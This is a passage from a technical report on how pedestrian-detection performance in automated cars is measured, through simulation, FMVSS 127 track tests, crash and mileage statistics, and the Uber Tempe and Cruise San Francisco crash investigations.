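Guo and colleagues also compared 20 saved versions of the iPad model, taken from two variants at different points late in training. Versions with higher overall and progress scores on recordings tended to drive better in simulation. Both collision-related terms, NC and TTC, were negatively correlated with driving performance in simulation, so versions that planned fewer collisions on recordings tended to drive worse.

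The iPad paper suggests that this happens because other road users react to the car only in simulation. A path that crosses in front of another car may count as a collision on the recording, even though a simulated driver would slow down. Comfort was also negatively correlated, probably because Bench2Drive's dangerous situations often require hard braking.

These negative correlations are weaker evidence than they look. All 20 versions come from the stable phase of training, so they differ less than separately developed models would, and the test set has only 50 clips. As in Wang's comparison, the outcome was overall driving performance, not the number of collisions.

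Wang's team mentions a Waymo study with the opposite result. Within one family of models, the models with lower errors on recordings also failed less often in simulation. Waymo's researchers varied the amount of training data and computing power, while the iPad versions come from two variants of one model, saved at different points in training. Much of the contrast may arise because the iPad versions cover a narrower range of performance, which can hide a correlation, although the two studies also used different scores.

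### What simulation leaves out

Most of these tests don't penalize slow detectors. In the test by Schreier's team, each detector covered 54 km in three days, an average of 0.75 km/h in real time, so the simulation evidently paused while the software ran. On Bench2Drive, the iPad model takes 43 milliseconds per decision and DriveAdapter takes 931, yet their Driving Scores are almost equal, at 65.0 and 64.2. A real car moving at 15 m/s would travel 0.6 m during iPad's delay and 14 m during DriveAdapter's.

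Simulated pedestrians also behave more simply than real ones. In the car-park test, the researchers set each pedestrian's speed and moment of crossing. A real person might hesitate, turn back, or jump out of the way when the car fails to slow down. Some of these reactions would prevent collisions that happen in the simulation, and others would cause new ones. Guo and colleagues list unexpected human behaviour, rare situations and varied environmental conditions among the things simulators often model poorly.

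Simulated sensors raise a similar problem. Schreier's detectors were trained on CARLA's simulated laser scans and then tested in CARLA, so the training and test data were of the same kind. Spray, dirt and low sun affect real scanners and cameras, but a simulator includes only the effects that someone has programmed. If one detector handles glare much better than another, a test without glare will not show it.

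Simulation can still be useful. *Sim2Val* (2025) compares a driving model's behaviour on real roads with its behaviour in simulated copies of the same events, such as intersections, bends and stops. Each copy replays two seconds of the recording and then lets the model drive for eight. The car's distances from the centre of its lane and from the nearest road user in simulation correlated highly with those on real roads.

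However, those measures cover ordinary driving, and the model started each simulation from a situation a real car had just been in. They do not show whether a simulated car would brake for a pedestrian as late or as hard as the real one. Researchers cannot test that with people on a public road, so they need a real car, a closed track and a dummy.

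## Track tests: whole vehicles facing pedestrian dummies

In a track test, testers drive a production car at a pedestrian dummy and record whether the car avoids it and, if not, how fast the car hits it. The result measures the performance of the whole system, from sensors to brakes, rather than the detector's bounding boxes and confidence scores.

### A single run

The US standard for automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, includes a crossing test at 60 km/h. An adult dummy with moving legs stands 4 m to the right of the line that the middle of the car will follow. From 67 m away, four seconds before the expected collision, the test driver keeps the car straight and at a constant speed. A motorised rig then moves the dummy across the road at 5 km/h, timed so that the dummy would meet the middle of the car's front if the car did not brake.

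That point of contact is called 50% overlap because the dummy has crossed half the car's width. At 25% overlap, the dummy has crossed only a quarter of it, so the point of contact would be nearer the side of the car.

When the car gives a warning or starts to brake, the driver releases the accelerator but does not touch the brake pedal. The run ends when the car stops, the dummy leaves the car's path, or the two touch. Under the US standard, any contact is a failure.

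A car that waits to react until the dummy is in front of it will fail. At 60 km/h, with the half-second delay and hard braking assumed in earlier sections, the car needs 28 m to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.7 seconds without braking. When the car must start reacting, the dummy is still about 1.4 m outside the path of a car 1.8 m wide. The car therefore has to predict that the dummy will keep walking, and detecting the dummy in every frame is of little use if the tracker classifies it as stationary.

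### The US standard

FMVSS No. 127 covers cars and light trucks of up to 4,536 kg. It requires pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) to work at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h, according to *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the eCFR, the online federal code, as of August 2026. The vehicle must avoid the dummy in all of the following tests.

| Dummy | Overlap | Car's speed (km/h) | Dummy's speed (km/h) | Light |
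|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult crossing from the right | 25% | 10–60 | 5 | day |
| adult crossing from the right | 50% | 10–60 | 5 | day and dark |
| adult crossing from the left | 50% | 10–60 | 8 | day |
| child crossing from behind parked cars | 50% | 10–50 | 5 | day |
| adult standing, facing away | 25% | 10–55 | 0 | day and dark |
| adult walking away from the car | 25% | 10–65 | 5 | day and dark |

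"Day" means at least 2,000 lux, and "dark" means at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon. Testers run the dark tests with low beams and again with high beams. The standard has no test at dusk or under street lights, and it uses the child dummy only in daylight.

The child test gives the car the least time to stop. Two cars are parked beside the lane, and the child walks out 1 m beyond the front one. From the middle of the approaching car, the child becomes visible about 1.6 seconds before the expected collision. At 50 km/h, the car is then 22 m away and needs almost 21 m to stop, which leaves time for one frame at ten frames a second.

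Suppose that two cars have the same detector and it finds the child in every visible frame. One car reacts to the first detection and stops. The other has a tracker that waits for four detections in a row, which takes another 0.3 seconds, and it hits the child at about 22 km/h. The two cars have identical detection scores, and only the track test shows the difference. (The dry test surface may allow harder braking than assumed here, which would give both cars slightly longer.)

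### When the standard takes effect

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the standard in May 2024. Its November 2024 amendment, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, corrected an error in the test with the hidden child but left the main requirements in place. As of December 2026, the compliance date is 1 September 2029 for most manufacturers and a year later for small ones.

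On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed to move the dates to September 2031 and September 2032. NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, announces only a proposed rule, although its headline sounds final and some news reports treated it that way. The public has 60 days to comment after official publication, and the 2029 date remains in force until NHTSA adopts a final rule.

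NHTSA's main reason for proposing a delay is that current cars do not pass. In preliminary tests, model-year 2025 vehicles had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is concerned that manufacturers might be unable to certify their vehicles under the present timetable and would then be barred from selling them (quoted in Land Line, *NHTSA*). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the proposal "an unnecessary delay" that endangers road users (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

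Carmakers had opposed the standard from the start. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that their trade association challenged it in court in January 2025. The court suspended the case the following month so the government could review the standard, and the case was still suspended in April 2026.

Official US pedestrian ratings have also been delayed. NHTSA had planned to add pedestrian AEB to its New Car Assessment Program starting with model year 2026, but postponed the change by a year after carmakers objected that some test procedures had not been published (Shepardson, 2025).

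### Contact or reduced speed

Not all programmes require the car to avoid the dummy completely. The EU and several other markets use UN Regulation 152 to approve new vehicles, and Euro NCAP rates cars for European buyers.

| Programme | Pedestrian tests | Result that counts |
|---|---|---|
| FMVSS No. 127 | adult and child dummies, day and dark | no contact |
| UN Regulation 152 | child dummy crossing at 5 km/h, car at 20–60 km/h, daylight | no contact at lower speeds, a limit on impact speed at higher ones |
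| Euro NCAP | dummies crossing and walking along the road, and crossing as the car turns, day and night | points towards a star rating |

China's 2021 standard for AEB in passenger cars, GB/T 39901, is voluntary, and the government has since drafted a mandatory replacement.

A car fails a no-contact test whether it brakes one frame too late or never brakes. A limit on impact speed distinguishes the two cases, but it also allows a car to pass when it hits the dummy below that limit.

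### Night tests

The American motoring organisation AAA (2025) tested 2024 and 2025 model-year cars on a closed course. An adult dummy crossed at a right angle in front of each car as it travelled at 40 km/h (25 mph). According to the fact sheet, the cars avoided the dummy in 60% of night tests, compared with 0% in AAA's 2019 tests. The 2019 finding that pedestrian AEB is ineffective in the dark is therefore out of date.

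Even so, 60% is far below what FMVSS No. 127 requires. AAA's test was easier in that the cars travelled at 40 km/h, while the standard's crossing test in the dark goes up to 60 km/h. A car needs about 14 m to stop from 40 km/h but 28 m from 60 km/h, so at the higher speed it would have to recognise the dummy from twice as far away.

Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) reports that the systems "failed to detect" the dummy about 40% of the time. But AAA measured how often the cars avoided a collision. The 40% would include any tests in which a car detected the dummy but braked too late, so it does not establish the detector's miss rate.

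Neither AAA's summary nor NHTSA's gives a detection score for the cars, so readers cannot use the results to check whether cars with better detectors hit fewer dummies. The results do show how often the whole system fails, which a detector's benchmark results cannot show.

### Reflective clothing

In January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published a study of what happens when the dummy changes clothes. Autobody News' *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention* names the cars as a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all 2023 models. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

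- white clothing
- black clothing
- black clothing with reflective strips
- black trousers and a highly reflective jacket

The cars approached the dummy at 40 km/h with no road lighting, with 10 lux on the crossing, and with 20 lux, the level the federal government recommends. FMVSS No. 127 leaves out the two lit conditions, which represent a dim street and a properly lit one. According to Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says*, two of the three cars hit the dummy in most runs.

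IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) concludes that clothes that make people stand out to drivers may keep automated braking systems from detecting them. IIHS's president called this "untenable" because road workers wear such clothes to be safe.

Three cars are too few to show how common the problem is, but AAA later found it in newer cars. By day, cars avoided a dummy in high-visibility clothing 95% of the time. At night, the clothing helped some cars avoid the dummy but stopped others from detecting it at all, so a pedestrian cannot know whether reflective clothing will make an approaching car more or less likely to detect them.

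Neither test establishes the cause. Reflective material sends the headlights' light straight back to the car, so a camera may record a few bright patches instead of a person's outline, and the detector may then miss the dummy. The detector may also find the dummy, only for a later check to discard it, as happened to the construction worker in the simulated tests by Borg and colleagues. The two faults look the same from outside the car, so the manufacturer needs the car's internal recordings to decide which part to repair.

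A benchmark could reveal the first fault if it included enough people in reflective clothing at night and reported the miss rate for them separately. The second fault would not show up in a benchmark, because the detector's output would be correct.

### What a perfect result proves

The US standard does not specify how many runs testers must do. Its table lists twelve combinations of dummy and light, counting low and high beams separately. Suppose testers run each combination once and the car never touches the dummy.

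If the car fails a share q of such runs, and the runs are independent, then

chance of passing all n runs = (1 − q)ⁿ

A car that fails one run in ten still has a 28% chance of passing all twelve, since 0.9¹² = 0.28. To find the highest failure rate that remains compatible with a perfect result at the usual 95% level, set the chance to 5% and solve for q:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all without contact | Highest compatible failure rate |
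|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even after twelve perfect runs, the car might hit the dummy in more than one in five future runs. The evidence for any one combination is weaker. The hidden child was tested only once, and one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

Real test runs may not be independent, because a car may behave almost identically whenever the conditions are the same. If so, repeating a run adds little information, and testers learn more by changing the speed, the lighting or the dummy's clothes. For example, a car that always fails to detect a dummy in a reflective jacket could pass 299 runs with a dummy in ordinary clothes.

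It is easier to show that a system is bad with track tests than to show that it is good. If a car hits the dummy in eight of ten runs, its true failure rate is almost certainly above 40%, so those ten runs are enough to show that it has a problem.

### Tuning to the test

Developers can tune their systems to a published test procedure. Zino writes in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* that carmakers are responding to IIHS ratings that now emphasise performance at night. Pedestrians benefit if carmakers respond by making their systems better at recognising people in the dark. But carmakers could also improve their results by training a detector on images of the test dummy, or by adjusting the tracker to someone who walks at exactly 5 km/h.

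FMVSS No. 127 limits this to some extent. Testers may choose any speed in the permitted range, so a car cannot pass reliably by working only at 20, 40 and 60 km/h. The rest of the test is more predictable. The crossing dummies move at a right angle to the car and never pause or turn back, and the car always drives straight ahead. The road is dry, the sensors are clean, there is no rain or fog, and the car never faces a low sun. Apart from the parked cars that some tests require, nothing may stand within 7.4 m of either side of the car's path.

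The reflective-clothing results are consistent with such tuning, because some systems failed after a change that the usual procedures do not include. The same failures could also come from a camera limit that no training would remove, so the results do not prove tuning. A fairer check would compare a car's performance with the standard dummy to its performance with several dummies its developers had never seen. If the car did much worse with the unfamiliar dummies, the published result would overstate how well it protects real people.

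### Braking for nothing

Every pedestrian test described so far has a dummy in the car's path, so a system that braked for any upright object would do well in all of them. FMVSS No. 127 therefore adds two tests in which the car should not brake. In the first, it drives over a steel roadworks plate, which can reflect radar strongly. In the second, it passes between two cars parked 4.5 m apart. The car fails if its system adds braking of 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more.

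Neither test includes a person or anything that looks like one, so a car could brake for every poster of a pedestrian, or for everyone waiting at the kerb, and still pass. Both tests take place at 80 km/h, but the standard requires pedestrian braking only below 73 km/h. If a manufacturer switched off the pedestrian function above that speed, the tests would not measure the function's false activations.

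The empty track also removes many other possible causes of false braking. Land Line reports that truck drivers have blamed false braking on overpass shadows and on guard rails in bends. Their trucks are too heavy to be covered by FMVSS No. 127, but a car's system could make similar mistakes. The standard does not allow overhead structures or guard rails at the test site.

NHTSA is asking for data on needless braking in its proposal to delay the standard. The track tests can supply very little of it. Each approach lasts about five seconds, and testers run each of the two tests with and without the driver braking, so a full set covers about 20 seconds of driving. A car that braked needlessly once an hour, at random moments, would have a more than 99% chance of passing.

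## Crash and mileage records: what happens on public roads

Crash records count the people a car hits over years of ordinary driving. The counts depend on where and when drivers travel, whether they leave the system switched on, and how often they would have braked without it. The records measure the outcome directly, but they contain almost no information about what the detector did.

### The same models with and without the system

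The simplest fair comparison uses models on which pedestrian AEB was optional. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022), an IIHS study, makes this comparison using nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes involving vehicles from model years 2017 to 2020. It adjusts for headlight quality and the driver's age and gender. Vehicles with the system had 25–27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 29–30% fewer that caused injury, depending on the method.

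The records for nearly 650 of the crashes also included the lighting, the speed limit and whether the car was turning. The table gives the results from IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022).

| Condition | Odds of a pedestrian crash with the system |
|---|---|
| daylight | 32% lower |
| dawn, dusk or night, with artificial lighting | 33% lower |
| night, no street lights | no difference |
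| speed limit up to 40 km/h (25 mph) | 32% lower |
| speed limit 48–56 km/h (30–35 mph) | 34% lower |
| speed limit 80 km/h (50 mph) or more | no difference |
| car turning | no difference |

The speed result fits the earlier calculations, in which the car has about six useful frames at 80 km/h, compared with 24 at 54 km/h. A turning car also has little warning, because a person on the side street enters its path only as it turns. But crash records cannot show whether the detector missed these people or the manufacturer designed the system not to brake in such situations.

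About 36% of fatal US pedestrian crashes in 2020 happened in the dark without lighting, compared with 14% of pedestrian crashes of all severities. If a system prevented none of the fatal crashes in unlit darkness and a third of the others, it would prevent about 21% of all fatal pedestrian crashes.

However, the finding of "no difference" is imprecise. If 14% of the 650 crashes happened in unlit darkness, that is about 90 crashes. With half of them involving equipped cars, a reduction of up to a third could be missed by chance.

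### Estimating how far the cars drove

Cicchino's first method divides crashes by the number of years the cars were insured. It treats a car that covers 5,000 km a year like one that covers 30,000. Her second method, quasi-induced exposure, estimates the amount of driving from the crash records by counting a type of crash that the system should not affect:

reduction = 1 − (pedestrian crashes / control crashes, with the system) / (pedestrian crashes / control crashes, without it)

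Being hit from behind is a common control because it happens more often the more a car drives and is mostly the other driver's fault. Suppose cars with pedestrian AEB hit 60 pedestrians and were hit from behind 1,500 times, while cars without it hit 100 pedestrians and were hit from behind 2,000 times. The ratios of pedestrians hit to hits from behind are 0.04 and 0.05, a reduction of 20%. Comparing 60 with 100 directly would give a reduction of 40%, which is too high because the equipped cars also drove less.

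The method leaves some differences between the two groups. People who pay extra for a safety system may also drive more carefully near crossings. They would then hit fewer pedestrians even with the system switched off, while other drivers would still rear-end them just as often.

Needless braking could also distort the control. If pedestrian AEB sometimes brakes unnecessarily and the car behind fails to stop, equipped cars have more control crashes, which makes the system look more effective than it is. For example, if false activations raised the number of rear impacts by 2%, a measured reduction of 8.5% would correspond to a true reduction of 6.7%.

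### PARTS and its smaller estimate

The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data and MITRE, a non-profit, analyses it. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) links equipment records for 98 million vehicles, from model years 2015 to 2023, to police reports from 16 states. The study again uses rear impacts as the control, and PARTS cites a comparison with actual mileage to support this choice.

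The table covers single-vehicle crashes in which the front of the car hit a pedestrian, a cyclist or someone on a device such as a scooter or wheelchair.

| Worst injury in the crash | Crashes with the system | Crashes without it | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| possible injury or worse | 4,173 | 13,047 | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% |
| moderate or worse | 3,077 | 9,557 | 7.9% | 2.1–13.3% |
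| serious or fatal | 1,268 | 4,223 | 10.0% | 1.5–17.8% |

Pedestrian AEB therefore helps, but much less than ordinary AEB, which cut crashes into the back of another vehicle by 49% in the same study. The estimates for pedestrian AEB were higher for model years 2020 to 2023 than for earlier cars, although the difference could be due to chance. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* had already reported a 9% reduction, the first statistically significant result for pedestrian AEB from PARTS. The two studies draw on the same pool of vehicles and crashes, so neither independently confirms the other.

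The 8.5% estimate is also less than a third of Cicchino's. Including cyclists may have lowered it, if some systems recognised only people on foot. PARTS also compares cars across different models, allowing for size class, while Cicchino compared cars of the same model. PARTS then reduces its estimate to account for vehicle age, because newer vehicles tend to have fewer crashes of every kind and are more likely to have the system. The published results do not show how much each difference contributes.

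### How much the adjustments matter

A later report, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), uses 7,447 crashes with complete records to examine which kinds of crash involve equipped cars unusually often. It does not estimate effectiveness, but the last column below applies the formula above to figures from its tables, without any adjustment.

| Lighting | Crashes with people outside the car | Share of cars with the system | Share in control crashes | Unadjusted reduction |
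|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 7,447 | 25.2% | 32.2% | 29% |
| daylight | 4,161 | 26.5% | 32.4% | 25% |
| dark, lit road | 2,056 | 23.9% | 32.0% | 33% |
| dark, unlit road | 804 | 22.4% | 28.9% | 29% |

The unadjusted 29% is more than three times the published 8.5%. The two analyses use slightly different sets of crashes, but most of the gap probably comes from adjusting for factors such as model year, state and driver. A small mistake in adjustments this large could noticeably change the remaining effect, and the 95% range does not cover that kind of error.

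The rows don't support the idea that pedestrian AEB stops working on unlit roads. If it prevented a third of crashes by day and none in unlit darkness, the value in the last row should be far below the daylight value. But if the true effect is only about 10% by day, these data could easily fail to show it disappearing at night. PARTS found no significant effect of lighting and calculates that it would have needed about 10,900 crashes to detect one. In track tests for IIHS's 2022 study, most of the small SUVs did worse in the dark.

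The clearest pattern was among people aged 15 to 19, where the car had pedestrian AEB in 29.3% of crashes, compared with 25.2% overall. PARTS suggests that teenagers may take more risks or come into view later. Rear impacts can't serve as a control here because they involve no pedestrian whose age could be compared. The share was only 20.6% for children aged 4 to 9, which gives no sign that the systems do worse with young children, though that group contains just 233 crashes.

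### Driverless taxis

Operators of driverless cars know exactly how far the cars have driven. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, its cars had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian. Human drivers would have had 93, according to the company's benchmark.

| | Waymo | Human benchmark |
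|---|---|---|
| pedestrian injury crashes | 7 | 93 |
| per million miles | 0.026 | 0.34 |
| 95% range per million miles | 0.010–0.053 | treated as known |

The reduction is 93%, and the range in the table corresponds to a reduction of 84% to 97%. That range uses the exact Poisson method, which Waymo applies to its crash rates.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed journal paper that describes the method. It covers the first 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the present total. Waymo's researchers produced both the paper and the newer figures. The company takes its crash data from reports it must file with NHTSA, and publishes the list of crashes so that others can repeat the count.

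Calculating the benchmark requires more judgement than counting the crashes. It uses police reports from the counties where Waymo operates, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. It is then scaled up on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. That figure is a national estimate for all injury crashes, and the share for pedestrians could be different. Without the correction, the expected number falls from 93 to about 63 and the reduction from 93% to 89%.

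The correction therefore makes little difference to the conclusion. A stricter comparison might matter more, because the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars without automatic braking. The benchmark also does not adjust for time of day. A careful driver in a new car would presumably hit fewer people than average, but Waymo says the mileage data needed to calculate the rate for unimpaired drivers are lacking.

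Even a 93% reduction provides little information about the detector, because a vehicle could achieve it by finding pedestrians early, slowing down wherever one might appear, or never speeding.

### How many miles a proof takes

The limit calculated earlier for track runs without contact has a counterpart for miles without a crash. If crashes occur at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5%, as before, gives

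highest rate compatible with zero crashes ≈ 3 / n

at the 95% level. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this to deaths in traffic. US roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher.

Waymo's crash records illustrate the rule. Its cars have had no crashes in three of the cities in which anyone involved was seriously injured.

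| City | Million miles | Serious-injury crashes expected of humans | Highest compatible rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Zero crashes in Los Angeles shows a reduction of at least 70%. The Atlanta record does not yet show whether there is a reduction, because even a car somewhat worse than a human driver could have gone 8.6 million miles without a crash by chance.

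Pedestrian deaths are rarer still. Cars killed 6,205 pedestrians in the US in 2019 over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.9 per billion miles. A fleet would need to drive 1.5 billion miles without killing a pedestrian to show that it matched the national average.

Suppose a developer updates its software with a new detector that halves the rate of pedestrian injuries, from one per 39 million miles to one per 78 million. To have an 80% chance of showing the difference, each version would have to drive about 1.9 billion miles, seven times as far as the whole fleet has driven so far. The developer will have replaced both versions long before then, so it must rely on a proxy to compare them.

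### Unexpected braking and systems switched off

Authorities learn of needless braking mostly through complaints. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 owners complained of unexpected braking within nine months. That same month, it opened another into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints. It widened the Honda investigation to about three million cars in 2024.

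Owners filed roughly one complaint for every 1,200 Teslas. This ratio doesn't measure how often the cars braked falsely, because many owners never complain, one complaint can describe dozens of incidents, and some drivers may have missed a real hazard that the car braked for. Many of the Tesla complaints also concerned braking under cruise control. Neither investigation was specifically about pedestrian detection, and opening an investigation does not establish that a car is defective.

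Crash counts give an indirect hint of how often the cars brake unnecessarily. Waymo's data include 88 injury crashes in which the front of one vehicle hit the back of another. That is 48% fewer than the benchmark, whereas injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% fewer. In some of the 88, a driver may have run into a Waymo car that had braked unnecessarily. The published totals do not separate these from crashes in which the Waymo car had good reason to brake or was the car behind.

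A driver who is tired of false alarms may switch the system off, and it then protects nobody. If the system prevents a share e of pedestrian crashes when it is on, and a share s of drivers switch it off, the reduction across all equipped cars is

e × (1 − s)

provided those drivers have the same risk of a crash as the others. Suppose that a strict confidence threshold prevents 20% of crashes and 5% of drivers switch the system off. A looser one prevents 25%, but its false alarms lead 30% of drivers to switch it off. The strict version cuts crashes by 19% and the loose one by 17.5%, although the loose one has the higher recall and does better in any track test with a dummy in the road.

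The PARTS data show which cars left the factory with pedestrian AEB but not whether it was on when they crashed. If one driver in ten had switched it off, the measured 8.5% would correspond to 9.4% for those who left it on. Knowing how many drivers switch it off would help distinguish a system that fails to stop for people from one that drivers won't tolerate.

### The missing link to detection scores

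None of these studies compares a deployed system's crash record with its detection scores, and there appears to be no public study that does. The first obstacle to such a study is that carmakers rarely publish scores for the detectors in their production cars. The detectors on public leaderboards are mostly research models that never went on sale.

The crash data also lack the detail that such a study would need. PARTS combines carmakers' data so that nobody can identify one company's results. The data do not distinguish camera-only systems from those with a camera and radar, or one calibration from another. Police reports do not record whether or when a car first detected the person it hit.

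Even with all of that information, researchers would have few crashes per model to analyze. If one model's detector reduced pedestrian crashes by 10% and another's by 20%, they would need about 1,100 pedestrian crashes for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The PARTS study included 4,173 crashes of equipped cars across 168 models, an average of 25 per model.

Researchers could group the cars by detector instead, since different models can share one. They would run each detector on the same recordings and compare its scores with the crash record of every car that uses it. At 1,100 crashes per detector, the PARTS data would cover three detectors, which is far too few to estimate a correlation.

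## Crash investigations: where the chain broke

Test cars and driverless taxis record what their software detected, predicted and commanded, so investigating a single crash can show what the detector did, which crash statistics cannot. Detailed accounts of two such crashes are public. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her. Each car had detected the woman several seconds before hitting her.

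### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of detections

The woman in Tempe was pushing a bicycle across a dry, street-lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber's car, a modified Volvo XC90, approached at 72 km/h. Its software did all the driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. This table is adapted from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

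| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object, alternating | stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
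| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

The predictions were wrong because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed. With only one position, it could not calculate a speed, so it usually treated the object as stationary. If the class then stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that an object classed as a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane, but the woman was walking across it. She covered roughly 9 m between the first detection and the impact, so two positions a second apart would have shown that she was heading for the car's lane, however the software classified her.

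The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and doing so once would not have been enough to predict that she would cross. Away from crosswalks, it did not predict by default that pedestrians would cross. It could predict a crossing from a person's measured movement, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking hard within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, or at least 2.1 seconds before impact. The half-second delay and hard braking assumed in earlier sections give almost the same limit. At 2.1 seconds before impact, the software was predicting a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

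### A deliberate pause before braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the woman was about 22 m away. Stopping in that distance would have required decelerating at more than 8 m/s², but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s².

In such an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this pause because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

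Removing the pause alone would probably not have prevented the collision. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so deceleration took 1.4 seconds to rise from zero to 7 m/s². By a rough calculation, a car that started braking immediately within these limits would still have hit her at about 50 km/h. The pause made the impact harder, but the last chance to stop had passed about a second earlier, when the predicted path was wrong.

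The Volvo also had its own pedestrian AEB, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement with its AEB active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

Those results are encouraging but rough. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, which is the assumption most in doubt at night. The impact speeds also fit poorly with another figure in the NTSB's report, a maximum speed reduction of 45 km/h for a pedestrian. Braking from about 70 km/h, the car would still be moving at 25 km/h or more. Better evidence comes from Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, which drove a standard XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car avoided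 the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. The agency listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors and concluded that the company had not managed the known limits of its software.

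### How a benchmark would have scored those frames

If the recording has ten frames a second, there are 56 frames between the first detection and the impact. If every box also fits the woman well enough to match, the detector's recall for her depends entirely on which classes the tester accepts as correct.

| Class that counts as finding her | Frames | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| any | 56 | 100% |
| bicycle | 23 | 41% |
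| pedestrian | 0 | 0% |

A tester could defend the first rule, since a car should brake for anything solid in its path. Bansal and colleagues ignore class when they calculate recall for this reason, and the detector could have scored full marks on their metric. The last rule gives the worst possible score, but the score would be the same if the car had detected nothing, so a developer could not use it to trace the problem to the tracker.

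After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. If the classes had kept changing as before, this fix would not have improved any of the three recalls, although it might have corrected the predicted path. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software, which also allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks, started braking more than four seconds before the time of the original impact.

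The nuScenes benchmark counts pedestrians only up to 40 m away, a distance the car covered in the last 2.1 seconds, so almost every scored frame would have come too late for braking to prevent the collision. A rule against changing an object's class, like the one this crash inspired, would have flagged the sequence, but a delay metric that accepted any class would have recorded no delay.

### San Francisco: a track lost at the wrong moment

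On 2 October 2023, at about 9:30 p.m., a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. She walked through the lane of a Cruise car with nobody on board and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

Cruise (2024) released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined its several timelines into one. The main events are these:

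| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The car starts tracking the woman. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her. The Cruise car is travelling at 28 km/h. |
| −2.0 | The software drops her track and afterwards detects her only intermittently. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, 6.6 m from the point of impact. |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h. |
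| +1.78 | The car stops. |
| +1.83 | The car starts moving again. |
| +8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 6 m. |

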